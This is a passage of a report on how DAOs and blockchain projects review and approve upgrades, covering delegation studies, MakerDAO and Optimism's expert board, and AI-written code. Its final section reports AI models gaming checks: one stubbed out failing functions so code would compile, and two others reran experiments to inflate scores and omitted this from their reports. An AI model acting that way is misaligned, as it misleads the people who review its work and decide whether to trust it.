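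Delegation gives experts more weight but loses information, because people who delegate no longer contribute their own. In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022) worked out when delegating is worthwhile. In their model, all voters want the right answer to a question with two options, and they know who the experts are and how often the experts are right. Each non-expert also knows their own accuracy, which lies between 50% and that of an expert.

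The researchers proved that some pattern of delegation always makes such a group right more often than if everyone voted, and that nobody in the group would then want to change their choice. Abstention has no such guarantee. But only the least informed people should delegate, and the gains are small. These are the figures for groups in which experts are right 70% of the time and the others are spread evenly between 50% and 70%:

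| Rule | 5 people, 1 expert | 15 people, 3 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Best use of delegation | 73.1%, with about 22% of non-experts delegating | 84.3%, with about 16% delegating |
| Best use of abstention | 72.4%, with 40% of non-experts abstaining | 84.9%, with 40% abstaining |
| All non-experts abstain | 70.0% | 78.4% |

In the group of five, two delegations to the expert are enough to make the group right less often than if everyone had voted. The expert then holds three of the five votes and decides alone, so the group is right 70% of the time.

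A condition in the paper gives a rule of thumb for when delegation cannot help an odd-sized group with one expert. If the expert is right 70% of the time and even the worst-informed person is right more than 60.4% of the time, delegation cannot improve on everyone voting. At 60.4% accuracy, two independent voters who agree are as reliable as the expert. If the expert is right 90% of the time, the threshold rises to 75%.

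Delegation is therefore most useful when experts know far more than everyone else, as is usual with code. Suppose the expert in the group of five is right 90% of the time and the others are still right 50% to 70% of the time. The group is right about 79% of the time if everyone votes, and 90% of the time if the expert decides alone. Mooers and colleagues found that the best use of either delegation or abstention would raise the group's accuracy by 14%, to about the expert's own level.

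### How people delegated in two experiments

Mooers and colleagues tested the theory with 300 people, mainly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College, who took part over Zoom. Groups of 5 or 15 chose which of two boxes contained a prize. Each participant received a hint and was told the probability that it was right, which was 70% for experts and between 50% and 70% for non-experts. In some rounds non-experts could vote or delegate to an expert, and in others they could vote or abstain. If there were several experts, the computer picked one at random to receive the delegated vote.

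Participants abstained at about the rate recommended in theory but delegated at two to three and a half times the recommended rate. At the recommended rate, slightly fewer than one of the four non-experts in a group of five would delegate on average. At twice that rate, nearly two would, and two delegations give the expert three of the five votes, a majority.

Delegation gave worse results than universal voting in three of four comparisons, but the differences were not statistically significant. The two rules led to the same choice more than 70% of the time, which left few rounds to compare. The researchers therefore simulated 100,000 repetitions of the experiment by resampling participants, keeping each person's decisions together. In groups of five, when the rules disagreed, delegation was typically right 46% of the time and universal voting 54%. They disagreed in about a quarter of rounds,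 so delegation lowered these groups' overall accuracy by roughly two percentage points.

In a second experiment, 550 people recruited online watched 300 dots for one second and judged whether a few of them were drifting left or right. The 20% of each group with the best recent scores served as experts. In the easier version, the experts were right 63% of the time and the others 58%. Participants didn't know these figures. They estimated their own accuracy well but guessed that the experts were right 71% of the time. They again delegated much more than they abstained, and delegation again did worse than universal voting in groups of 5, 15 and 125.

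The researchers suspect that people compare themselves with the expert and forget that others are delegating too. Someone whose hint is 65% accurate can see that the expert's 70% is better. In the first experiment, 37% of people whose hints were at least 65% accurate delegated in groups of five, but only 9% abstained when abstaining was the alternative to voting. Participants may also have wanted to outweigh other poorly informed voters. However, they learned after each round how many others had delegated, and this had almost no effect on what they did next.

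These results are a better guide to votes about a project's goals than to votes about code. Participants had independent information that was nearly as good as the experts', so the group lost useful information each time one of them delegated. Token holders who have all read the same misleading description have much less to contribute. But the experiments also told participants who the experts were, which made delegation easier than it is in a DAO.

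Mooers and colleagues describe an experiment by Berinsky and colleagues (2025) in which groups of people who knew each other answered general-knowledge questions and could pick a delegate. Votes tended to move toward more competent people, although the groups did not become significantly more accurate. Unlike the participants, most token holders have never met the people they might choose.

### How token holders use delegation

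*What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?* (Hall and Miyazaki, 2024) studied 18 DAOs on Ethereum, with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. On average, holders had delegated 17% of the voting tokens to someone else. Smaller holders delegated more than large ones, and a few popular delegates received much of the total.

Delegates voted on only 33% of proposals on average, according to Hall's summary for the investment firm a16z, *What happens when anyone can be your representative?* If every delegate had held the same number of tokens, delegation would have added only about 6% of voting power to a typical vote. The true figure is probably higher, because delegates who voted more often held more tokens.

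Addresses that had voted more often in the past were also more likely to delegate, so delegation did little to bring in holders who ignored votes altogether. Websites that helped holders find a delegate did more to increase participation. Hall and Miyazaki compared DAOs before and after they opened such sites with DAOs that had none, and estimated that the sites substantially raised both delegation and voting.

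*Unveiling the Impact of Delegated Voting on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* reports that DAOs that adopted delegation had more participation and made better decisions than others. Participation rose most on complex, urgent or operational proposals. Over time, however, voting power became more concentrated, and new and active voters took part less. Delegates may also stop judging for themselves. A 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, cited in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, found that people who received delegated votes became more engaged but also more inclined to follow the majority.

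### Expertise or visibility

A holder who wants to delegate on Tally can choose from tens of thousands of addresses. The site can sort them by voting power, by number of delegators or at random. *Fairness in Token Delegation* argues that such rankings help popular delegates become more popular. At ENS, 6,614 accounts had delegated to a single address, and two others had more than 4,000 delegators each. But these delegates may have earned their following, and the study did not test how the order of the list affects choices. Tally could test this by varying the order between visitors.

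Evidence from Uniswap also suggests that visibility attracts votes. Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*, found that delegates with ties to major venture capital firms attracted a disproportionate share of votes, as did delegates who owned few tokens themselves. Delegates whose earlier proposals had passed also tended to gain votes. A well-known firm may employ good engineers, but a holder cannot tell from its name whether any of them will read the next upgrade.

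*Actions Over Tokens* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey with data on more than 66,000 potential delegates in seven DAOs, and found that people who showed motivation and commitment to the project were more likely to receive votes. This is a sensible way to choose a representative, but a committed delegate may be no better at reading code than the holders who chose them.

It is also unclear how well delegates represent their delegators' interests. *Fairness in Token Delegation* used a language model to extract the concerns of 391 forum participants from about 15,000 posts. Its abstract says that delegations often conflict with holders' priorities, but the paper gives no figure for how often. The sample is probably unrepresentative, because the researchers could reliably link only about 0.5% of the delegates on Tally to a forum account, and people who post under a recognizable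 name probably differ from those who don't.

None of these studies tests whether delegates can find a fault in code. Holders can see how often a delegate votes, how many tokens they have and how well they write, but have little way to judge this skill. A project could test candidates on an old upgrade with a known fault and publish who found it.

### Whether MakerDAO's delegates voted better

MakerDAO has tried to encourage effort from its delegates by paying them. From October 2021, it paid those who disclosed their identity and conflicts of interest up to $12,000 a month, according to *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?* (Fan, Shu and Xie, 2025). Pay rose with the square root of the tokens a delegate represented, so a delegate with 2,500 tokens earned half the maximum and one with 10,000 earned the maximum. Delegates received nothing if they voted too rarely or did not publish their votes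 and reasons often enough.

After MakerDAO's delegation program began, average participation rose from 4.5% to 10% of all tokens, and the largest voter's average share of the votes fell from 48% to 26%. Delegation therefore appears to have spread power, at least in the program's first two years.

Fan and colleagues also tried to measure vote quality. They classified 280 proposals by how the price of MKR, MakerDAO's token, moved relative to the wider market on the day the result became clear. They counted a vote as correct if it supported a proposal that seemed to raise the token's value or opposed one that seemed to lower it. In an average week, 46% of delegates' votes and 42% of other holders' votes were correct, weighted by voting power.

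Both figures are worse than a coin toss. Delegates voted yes 82% of the time, but yes was the correct vote on only 127 of the 280 proposals by the price test. Someone who voted yes at random 82% of the time would have been correct about 47% of the time. Delegates' small advantage over other holders is therefore weak evidence that they chose well. A token's price also moves for many reasons unrelated to a vote.

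The price test is especially unsuitable for detecting faults in code, because a hidden bug cannot affect the price until someone finds it. Under this method, a vote for Compound's faulty reward upgrade would have counted as correct if COMP's price had happened to rise that day.

The study did find that delegates with related experience were slightly more likely to vote correctly. It measured experience by whether a delegate had once owned tokens mentioned in the discussion or had voted on the same topics before, neither of which measures programming skill. Delegates who owned tokens whose prices moved sharply in the opposite direction from MKR were less likely to vote correctly, which suggests that conflicts of interest matter too.

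### Following different people on different topics

A Uniswap holder has to delegate an account's entire balance to one address, which then votes on grants, fees and code. The Internet Computer lets holders choose whom to follow separately for each topic. They lock their tokens in accounts called neurons, which can automatically copy the votes of other neurons. A holder could follow experienced programmers on software releases and vote personally on policy.

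Automatic following can raise turnout without more people considering a proposal, as can the votes that stakers inherit at Juno. This effect may help explain why *Democracy for DAOs* found high participation on the Internet Computer.

Holders can, for example, follow CodeGov, a team of developers who review technical proposals and vote on them independently. CodeGov's own neuron follows these reviewers on technical topics and a different set of people on general policy. The reviewers publish their votes and reasons on the forum of the DFINITY Foundation, the Internet Computer's main developer.

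### Checking that the program matches its source code

Before reviewers read a release's source code, they can check that it matches the compiled program that computers will run. Compiled programs are hard for people to read, and a dishonest developer could publish harmless source code alongside a program built from something else. The Internet Computer's releases therefore have reproducible builds, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source code should get exactly the same file.

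The forum thread *Proposal to elect new release rc--2025-06-19_03-24* (2025) gives voters a command that performs most of the check:

1. It downloads the official system file that the network's machines would install.
2. It builds the same file from the published source code on the reviewer's own computer.
3. It calculates a hash of each file, a string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing even one character of a file produces a different hash.
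4. The reviewer compares the two hashes with each other and with the one in the proposal's payload.

If all three match, the program up for a vote came from the published code. Someone who cannot program can make this comparison, but the command downloads its checking script from DFINITY's own code repository, so a cautious reviewer would also read the script.

A hash would have exposed the code swap at Tornado Cash, because the replacement code would have had a different hash. It would not have helped Juno, whose published code already contained the wrong address. Reproducible builds also take work to maintain. The June 2025 release removed an earlier attempt to fix builds that came out differently each time, because it had not addressed the cause.

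### What a published review tells a lay voter

In *NNS Updates 2025-06-13*, Tim (2025), a CodeGov reviewer, examined two proposals to upgrade the Internet Computer's voting system and its registry, which records how the network is set up. Tim voted for both and gave the same reasons each time: the build succeeded, the hashes matched, the changes matched their descriptions, and the thinking behind them was sound.

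The review then explains every change, 11 in the first proposal and four in the second. Tim objected to none of them, but several of the notes would let a holder who cannot read code ask a useful question:

| What Tim reported | What a holder could ask |
|---|---|
| The code that pays out voting rewards now produces a 32-byte account identifier instead of a 28-byte one | Have the developers tested payments to existing accounts? |
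| The developers are again moving to a newer version of the programming language Rust, with a workaround for the problem that made tests fail last time | Do all those tests now pass? |
| The developers labeled a group of tests of the voting system as unreliable, because they often ran out of time | Could a real failure go unnoticed? |
| The developers removed a test that checked the voting system's entire stored data, because it had become unwieldy | Which tests now cover the same data? |
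| The registry will split large messages into pieces, which is a breaking change | Which programs could stop working, and do their owners know? |

There may be good answers to all of these questions. Without the review, though, most holders would not have known to ask them.

A review can also correct a misleading list of changes. The June 19 release contained 29 changes, and its notes listed "Enable incremental manifest computation on the NNS" twice. Someone reading only the notes would assume that the release turned this feature on. Hamish, another CodeGov reviewer, explained in the release thread that the second entry reversed the first, so the release left the feature off. This explanation was much more useful than his verdict, which was that both entries looked fine and matched their descriptions.

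Manvick, a reviewer from another group called ZenithCode, examined the same release. One change made the network retry failed web requests through an intermediary server. Manvick wrote that this would eventually let applications reach services such as Stripe, a payments company. Hamish wrote that the retries would fail for now because the servers at the other end still rejected them. The reviews contain different information, which is some evidence that the reviewers worked independently.

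All three reviewers voted in favor, so their reviews show what they examined but not how often they catch faults. Most of the notes also cover one change at a time. The faults at Compound came from conflicts between new code and old records or an old market, and a reviewer could accurately describe each change in such an upgrade without noticing the conflict.

### Why reviewers should publish before they vote

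A neuron that follows several reviewers needs a way to combine their votes, and if it follows the majority, it can approve a faulty release even when one of them has noticed the fault. Suppose three reviewers examine a faulty release, and each has an independent 30% chance of noticing the fault. If they vote without talking to each other, the majority will reject the release only if at least two of them notice the fault, which happens about 22% of the time.

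If each reviewer publishes a clear explanation of any fault they find before the others vote, one discovery is enough to persuade all three. The chance that at least one of them notices the fault is about 66%, so the same three people would stop three times as many faulty releases without reading more.

Condorcet's calculation treats every vote as an opinion of equal value, so it does not show the advantage of having a reviewer who can demonstrate a fault. A demonstration is better evidence than an opinion because other programmers can confirm it. Reviewers should therefore examine the code separately, so that they don't all overlook the same things, and then compare findings while they can still change their votes.

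Holders who follow these reviewers add an independent check only if they control enough votes to affect the result, or if the developers take the findings seriously anyway. If the holders of most of the voting power follow the organization that wrote the release, outside reviewers can still warn people, but they cannot stop the release by voting against it.

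## Optimism: expert approval with a veto for token holders

Optimism, one of the two blockchains on which Moonwell mainly runs, briefly gave independent reviewers the power to stop an upgrade. The reviewers, a board of programmers, had only advised for almost two years before they received that power in August 2025. Optimism abolished the board less than a year later.

Holders of Optimism's token, OP, vote through delegates in a body called the Token House. The company OP Labs develops the software, and the Optimism Foundation and an elected Security Council sign the transactions that install each upgrade, so a vote alone does not change the software.

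### A board that could only advise

The Optimism Foundation proposed the Developer Advisory Board in October 2023. The board's charter, in the Foundation's *Developer Advisory Board*, gave it no vote on upgrades. Its first job was to judge grant requests that required engineering knowledge, and the Foundation said the board might later help delegates with technical proposals. The Foundation also chose the first members, including a professional code auditor known as Zach and a nonvoting representative of OP Labs.

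L2BEAT, a delegate and research group that monitors blockchains like Optimism, welcomed the board because delegates would no longer need the technical knowledge themselves. Another delegate suggested recording how often the board's advice changed a decision. A third supported the board but complained that holders had no say in its membership, which felt like "rubber stamping what the foundation wants to do". Delegates ratified the members by about 45 million votes to 45,000.

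By May 2024 the board was writing plain-language summaries of upgrades. In the forum thread Optimism's *[FINAL] Protocol Upgrade #7*, a delegate who was not a developer wrote that these summaries made informed voting possible, and that the alternative would have been to abstain or follow somebody else. This is good evidence that the summaries were readable, but voters cannot tell from a readable summary whether the code works.

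### What a fault proof does

Optimism's users keep much of their money in a contract on Ethereum and can withdraw it there. Before paying out a withdrawal, the contract must check what the user owns on Optimism. It does this using a short value computed from all of Optimism's records, which anyone can use to prove a fact about them. Until June 2024, only one account could post this value, so users had to trust its operator to be honest.

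A fault proof lets anyone post the value and anyone else dispute it. The board's summary, in Optimism Developer Advisory Board's *[FINAL] Protocol Upgrade #7*, describes the process as a game:

1. Someone posts a value and puts up a bond, which is money they lose if the value is wrong.
2. Anyone who disagrees can challenge it by putting up a bond of their own.
3. The two sides narrow down where their calculations diverge, adding to their bonds as they go.
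4. If neither gives up, they reach a step so simple that Ethereum can check it directly. The loser's bonds go to the winner.

Each round of narrowing halves the part in dispute, so two people who disagree about a million-step calculation can find the first step they dispute in about 20 rounds. Optimism's version allows up to 73 rounds.

A bug in this game could let a thief win with a false value and withdraw other people's money. OP Labs therefore added software that monitors every posted value and a further delay on withdrawals after a dispute ends. During that delay, a guardian can reject a false result or go back to letting only the trusted account post values.

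### A warning before the vote

OP Labs had commissioned an audit of the safeguards but not of the game itself. Under its published audit framework, a failure of the safeguards could threaten Optimism's existence, whereas a failure of the game would only damage its reputation. The upgrade was due to launch on June 10, 2024, before an audit contest for the game that was due in July.

Zach wrote the board's neutral summary and then said he would vote no himself. In the Optimism thread he estimated an over 80% chance that the game still contained critical bugs, because the code was extremely complex and no outsider had audited it. He trusted the safeguards' code, but the safeguards also depended on people noticing a fraud and acting in time. Waiting for an audit that Optimism had already paid for would avoid most of the risk. Another delegate, Tane, suggested approving the upgrade but delaying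 its launch until after the contest, and Zach said this would satisfy him.

Mofi, an engineer at OP Labs, replied that audits did not guarantee safety and that for much of the system, developers learned more by running the code. Optimism already relied on people to catch errors, since the guardian might have to intervene if the trusted account posted a false value. OP Labs would also pay outsiders who reported bugs.

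The developers wrote in the Optimism thread that the game had been running on a test network since March 19 and had resolved every dispute correctly. However, Offchain Labs' *Security Disclosure* describes two serious flaws in that test version. Offchain Labs, a rival developer, reported them privately on March 22, and OP Labs fixed them on April 25. One attack could have made the system accept a false history. The test network still produced correct results for the roughly five weeks before the fix because nobody there used the flaw to cheat.

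L2BEAT voted in favor. It regarded the vote as support for the general direction and trusted the Foundation and OP Labs to decide when the code was ready. SEED Latam, another delegate, abstained because of the risk to Optimism's reputation. The ballot, the Optimism Foundation's *Protocol Upgrade #7*, mentioned the guardian's power to intervene but not the missing audit, which voters had to learn about from the forum.

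The upgrade passed by 58.4 million votes to about 144,000, according to Agora, the website where Optimism's delegates vote. In the same week, the delegates voted 29.8 million to 17 million against renewing the council that enforced the forum's code of conduct. So they were willing to vote no, but a detailed warning from their own technical adviser persuaded almost none of them to vote against the upgrade. OP Labs kept the June 10 launch date.

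### What the audits found

Three audits followed. The firms Spearbit and Cantina each did one, and the third was a Code4rena contest, *Optimism Superchain* (2024), in which 34 individuals and teams submitted reports. Code4rena counted 16 distinct vulnerabilities. The contest's judge, "obront", was apparently Zach, who used the name zachobront on the forum. If so, Zach had predicted serious bugs and then helped rate the severity of those reported.

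OP Labs chose 12 findings from the three audits to fix immediately. Mofi's *Upgrade Proposal #10* ranked two as high severity, three as medium and seven as low. One high-severity flaw let a challenger defeat a correct value by using information from a later block. The other might have let an attacker run arbitrary code inside the machine that settles disputes, although the auditors had not demonstrated this and OP Labs thought it infeasible. A medium-severity flaw let an attacker skip a waiting period and insert false data.

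In August 2024, just over two months after the launch, the Foundation switched back to the trusted account, according to The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits*. Nobody had exploited the flaws, and OP Labs said users' money was never at risk. But users had to restart pending withdrawals, and some would wait 13 days for their money.

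Zach's forecast had held up well. Cantina rated its worst finding "critical", but OP Labs rated it "high" on the scale from its bug bounty, so whether any of the bugs was critical depends on the scale. OP Labs had also been right that the safeguards could contain a problem, although no attacker had tested them.

### A repair that no outsider had reviewed

OP Labs put the fixes into an upgrade called Granite. Delegates had to declare on the forum that it was ready before voting could begin. One delegate wrote that the post made sense but that they could not personally confirm it was all fine, and added, "I will trust the auditors and developers here."

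The auditors had found the bugs but had not reviewed the fixes, as Mofi said in the proposal. The board repeated this in its summary and said it had not reviewed them either. OP Labs had reviewed its own work and considered an outside review unnecessary because its framework did not require an audit of the code involved. In May, Mofi had classified the game under failures of safety that harm Optimism's reputation. In August, he classified the same contracts under failures that interrupt service, a category for which the framework required no audit.

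The board's summary was clear on the main point but got a detail wrong. One fix capped the input to a mathematical function at 112,687 bytes. OP Labs reported that the largest input anyone had used was 1,187 bytes, so the cap was about 95 times larger, which OP Labs described as roughly "2 orders of magnitude". The board told delegates that the cap was twice the largest input. The mistake was harmless because it understated the margin, but voters who relied on the summary had no reason to notice it.

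Critics made several objections in Optimism's *Upgrade Proposal #10* and elsewhere in the same discussion:

| Objection | OP Labs' reply |
|---|---|
| A repair of faulty code should have an audit of its own. | The safeguards had passed an audit, and none of the new findings got around them. |
| Frequent use of the safeguards would leave users relying on a few trusted people again. | Reducing bugs was important, and running the system would achieve that fastest. |
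| OP Labs had ignored requests to wait for the audits. | Audits were incomplete too, and Granite fixed three problems that all of them had missed. |

The last reply is only partly convincing. A bounty hunter reported one of the three problems, and another, a shortage of memory, had already caused a failure on a test network. Developers can use both bounties and test networks before a launch. Tane answered that launching before the audits were complete was not necessarily why OP Labs found these problems, and asked whether anyone had even discussed the earlier requests to wait.

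L2BEAT supported Granite because the known bugs needed fixing, but warned that repeated emergencies could destroy confidence in the system. It cited its researcher Luca Donnoh, who had argued that an attacker could merely claim to know of a bug. If people believed defenders were certain to lose their bonds, too few might put up money to challenge a false value.

Granite passed by 47.06 million votes to 5,400. The vote was weak evidence that delegates trusted the fixes, because the same upgrade would also reopen the system to everyone. Delegates could not vote to install the fixes but keep the trusted account until somebody had checked them.

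### Approval by seven programmers

In August 2025 Optimism introduced optimistic approval, under which an upgrade takes effect unless enough voters object. The Developer Advisory Board now had to approve each upgrade first, by at least five votes out of seven. Both houses elected the board's members. *Season 8 Developer Advisory Board Charter amendment*, by wildmolasses, also barred anyone affiliated with the core development organizations from serving on it. This made the board more independent than the earlier one, which had included a representative of OP Labs.

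The board checked whether an upgrade did what its text claimed, whether the payload matched and whether the authors had left out any drawbacks. After the board decided, four groups had seven days to object. Optimism's *Introducing improvements to the Protocol Upgrade process* lists them as token holders' delegates, the operators of blockchains that use Optimism's software, application developers and end users. The last three made up a second chamber, the Citizens' House. A veto required objections from 17% of each of two groups, 14% of each of three, or 11% of each of the four.

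If 16% of delegates and 16% of blockchain operators objected, for instance, the upgrade would go ahead. If 14% of application developers also objected, it would stop, because at least 14% of each of three groups would then have objected. Token holders could not veto anything alone, even if all their delegates objected. Voters had to meet the same thresholds to overrule the board's rejection of an upgrade.

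The new rules ended the compulsory vote, so lay delegates needed to act only if an upgrade seemed to harm their interests. The voting record gave some support for this change. In the 14 numbered upgrade votes that Agora lists from Upgrade 2 to Upgrade 16, opposition never reached 0.5% of the votes for and against, so delegates had not stopped any of these upgrades.

Six upgrades went through the veto procedure in this form. Two were routine maintenance, which did not need the board's approval:

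| Upgrade | Board's decision | Opposition, with at least 17% needed from two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 16a (maintenance) | Not required | 1.97% |
| Onchain Controls | Approved | 0.3% |
| 17 | Approved 7–0 | 1.23% |
| 18 | Approved 6–0 | 3.57% |
| 18a (maintenance) | Not required | 1.1% |
| 19 | Approved | 0.47% |

The board rejected none of the four upgrades it considered, and voters vetoed none of the six. The board's record is hard to interpret because the board saw upgrades early and gave feedback before voting, so it may have had faults corrected by then. Publishing what the board asked OP Labs to change would have been more informative.

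The board's voting page for Upgrade 18 was mistakenly set to require seven votes instead of five. With six votes in favor and none against, the page displayed "Failed", so the Optimism veto ballot had to include an explanation that the board had approved the upgrade.

### Flaws that developers kept private

Upgrade 18 also installed Kona, a second fault-proof program, as a backup. In *Upgrade 18*, Paul told voters that an audit and extensive testing had taken place. The board's vote ended on January 27, 2026. That day, an audit identified three cases in which Kona's results could differ from Optimism's correct history, according to Optimism's *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* (2026).

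Auditors confirmed the fixes in February, and Optimism made them public in late March, after the last affected operator had updated its software. Token holders therefore had their week to object while the flaws were still secret. The secrecy was reasonable because publishing a flaw before fixing it helps attackers, and no money was at risk while Kona was only a backup. But the public could not consider the most relevant new evidence.

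Upgrade 17 had similarly fixed two medium-severity flaws that the summary on the board's ballot did not mention. Optimism's *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* made them public in December 2025. One let an attacker create a transaction whose input was too large for the fault proof to process on Ethereum. To exploit either flaw, an attacker would have had to post about 300 ether in bonds, and would have lost them if the guardian stepped in. After Granite, OP Labs had planned to handle any flaw that was expensive to exploit without going back to the trusted account, and it did so with these two.

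When developers cannot explain a flaw publicly, they can still tell the expert board's seven elected reviewers about it in confidence, and the reviewers can check that a vaguely described change is really a repair. Optimism did not say in its disclosures whether OP Labs told the board about these flaws.

### The argument that AI had made the board unnecessary

In July 2026 the Optimism Foundation asked token holders to dissolve the board. Its *Council Dissolution Proposal* argued that the board added work and complicated engineering schedules, and that blockchains using Optimism's software could increasingly decide for themselves which upgrades to adopt. It also argued that a main purpose of the board had been to help nontechnical delegates understand upgrades, and that recent progress in AI meant they were "now sufficiently empowered" to do so without a board.

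The Foundation gave no example of a delegate using AI to assess an upgrade, and no test of how well this worked. It also gave no figures on the delays the board had caused or the faults it had found. A delegate had asked in 2023 for a record of how often the board's advice changed a decision, and that record would have been useful here.

AI could plausibly improve on the board's summaries. An AI summary of the Granite proposal could have included the proposal's statement that no outsider had reviewed the fixes, and it might have avoided the board's arithmetic mistake. But the delegate who trusted the auditors had understood the post. The delegate lacked a way to find out whether the fixes worked, and a clearer explanation of the same text would not have provided one.

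By 2026 the board's primary job was to approve upgrades, with rules to keep it independent of the people who wrote the upgrades. Three of its seven members could block an upgrade by withholding their approval, unless voters overruled them. An AI model can advise a delegate to object, but the upgrade still goes ahead unless enough others object too. The model might find more faults than the board did, but showing that would require tests on real upgrades, and the model would not replace the board's power to refuse.

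L2BEAT objected that the Foundation was dismantling Optimism's councils one after another and giving up checks on its own power for convenience, but it abstained from the vote. The Foundation had said it would not provide operational support or help the board coordinate with the developers if the board survived. L2BEAT concluded that a board could not function on those terms, so voting to keep it would achieve little.

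The vote closed on July 15, 2026, according to L2BEAT's *governance review 100*. Holders dissolved the board by 22.33 million votes to about 198,000. The Citizens' House did not take part because Optimism had paused it. The short text on the Optimism Foundation ballot omitted the argument about AI, so the result does not show how many holders found that argument convincing. In a separate vote that ended the same day, holders approved 5.04 million OP to keep paying the Security Council, whose members sign upgrades but normally do not judge them.

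### The veto that remains

In June 2026, a month before token holders dissolved the board, Optimism began bypassing it by sending Upgrade 19b directly to a token-holder veto. Under this procedure, which is still in force, an upgrade passes unless holders of 20% of the votable OP object. At one point during the vote, the ballot showed 36,026 OP against, or 0.08%, which implies that a veto needed about nine million OP.

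Upgrade 19b was hard to judge. It combined six changes, one of which made Kona the main fault proof. The payload was thousands of characters long, too long for the forum post, so OP Labs put it in the comments. In March a reader had asked whether Kona would get another audit before it became the main system. In *Upgrade 19b*, Cruz mentioned an audit of the contract changes but not a new audit of Kona or the flaws found in January. A lay delegate could have noticed that gap and asked about it, but the process no longer required any independent programmer to do so.

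By early November, token holders had also had the chance to veto Upgrade 20 and seven maintenance upgrades, and had blocked none of them. The veto threshold is high but reachable. In August, holders cast 10.93 million OP against a plan to move tokens reserved for users into a fund for developing Optimism's ecosystem. The plan needed only an ordinary majority and passed, but that many votes would probably have been enough to veto an upgrade. No numbered upgrade between 2 and 16 had drawn more than about 254,000 votes against.

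## Approving changes written by AI

The Optimism Foundation argued that AI models can explain upgrades to lay voters. The models also write upgrades, much faster than people can read them. Moonwell's faulty upgrade changed only four files, but developers now use AI for changes so large that no one person reads them in full.

### A million lines in eleven days

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the translation took 11 days and added just over a million lines to the project. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and so has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

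Someone who read 300 lines an hour for six hours a day would need about 560 working days to read the new code once. A security audit is slower. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes eight audits by the security firm Dedaub, the largest covering more than 12,000 lines. If that audit took four people 30 working days, the upper end of Dedaub's range, each person covered about 100 lines a day. At that pace, one auditor would need 40 years to audit Bun.

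Sumner read a lot of the code but relied mainly on other checks. Two other instances of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not its author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. Bun also had about 60,000 existing tests, which the translation left intact because they were written in a third language. Before accepting the new version, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. The translation still introduced 19 known faults, which the developers have since fixed.

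A lay voter could follow most of that account. Voters don't need programming skill to ask whether the tests existed before the change, whether they all ran, and whether someone other than the author confirmed it. But Bun was an unusually easy case because a translation should behave exactly like the original, so the old tests define success. For a new feature, someone has to define the correct behavior and write new tests, and often the same AI model does both.

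### When the author's account is misleading

At one stage of the translation, Sumner told Claude to get every part of the program to compile, or turn into something a computer can run. Claude did this partly by replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. A proposal saying "all parts now compile" would have been true, and voters would have approved a program with pieces missing.

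*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a clearer case of misreporting. The research group Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better way of training AI models. Neither came close to matching a recent method that human researchers had developed. Both models reran almost identical experiments, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

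Suppose a useless method scores 50 points on average, and its score typically varies by one point from run to run. The best of ten runs will average about 51.5. A voter who sees only that score will think the method works. Learning how many runs there were would give them a reason to doubt it.

Human authors also exaggerate, but they have a reputation to lose, and voters can look up their past work. An AI model's record is harder to use because developers replace models every few months. The write-ups that Owen and Bye examined described the methods in detail and said nothing directly false, but they left out that the methods did little or already existed. Software that compares a proposal's description with its code could miss such omissions because every statement in the description might match the code.

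### What a proof can and cannot settle

A mathematical proof can establish that a program has some property in every case, whereas a test checks only particular cases. Another program, called a proof checker, can confirm each step of the proof. Voters then don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, which makes proofs especially attractive for code written by an AI model.

AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes how the security firm Trail of Bits prepared to review Miden, a system for proving that a computation was done correctly. Over six months, its AI agents built analysis tools and a mathematical model of the system. The work produced 95 machine-checked proofs covering a large part of Miden's core library. The tools also uncovered faults, including one that would have let an attacker forge signatures and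 steal money.

Someone still has to choose what to prove. A proof that Moonwell's oracle never reports a negative price would have been valid but would have missed the error, since the faulty price was $1.12. At Euler, an attempt to prove that no function can make a sound loan undercollateralized would have failed at the donation function and exposed the fault. Lay voters can help choose what to prove, because they can understand a requirement like "nobody can give away collateral they still need" without reading code.

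Changes to an AI model are harder to check than changes to ordinary software. A new version consists largely of billions of numbers adjusted in training, so even an expert has no lines of code to read. In *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents on blockchains, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) note that current methods can prove that a simple rule-based program meets its specification, but cannot do so for a large language model. Reviewers have to rely mostly on tests of the model's behavior.

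Such tests can miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. With a million conversations a day, the same model would fail about 100 times. A voter could reasonably ask how many conversations the developers tested and how they chose them.

### Who pays for a bad change, and whether it can be undone

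Compound's users voluntarily returned almost half of what they had wrongly claimed, and Juno's validators could rewrite their ledger. Other projects never recovered their losses. Ordinary software and AI models differ from blockchain code in what a developer can undo and in who suffers meanwhile:

| What changes | What the developer can undo | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Code that holds deposits on a blockchain | The code, often only after another vote, but rarely a theft | Depositors, borrowers and token holders |
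| A program that people install | The program, by restoring the old version, but not a leak of private data | Mainly users |
| An AI model that a company runs itself | The model, if the company kept the old one, but not what the new one has already done | Users and anyone the model's actions affect |
| An AI model that anyone can download | Very little, since copies stay in circulation | Potentially anyone |

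If a change is easy to reverse, token holders can vote after a limited trial. Bun's developers offered the translated program as a test version before its official release. Similarly, a company could give a new AI model to 1% of its users for a month and publish the results before asking for approval. Voters would then judge results instead of predictions. A trial is less useful against faults that cause harm only when an attacker finds them, such as Euler's, which an attacker exploited after eight months.

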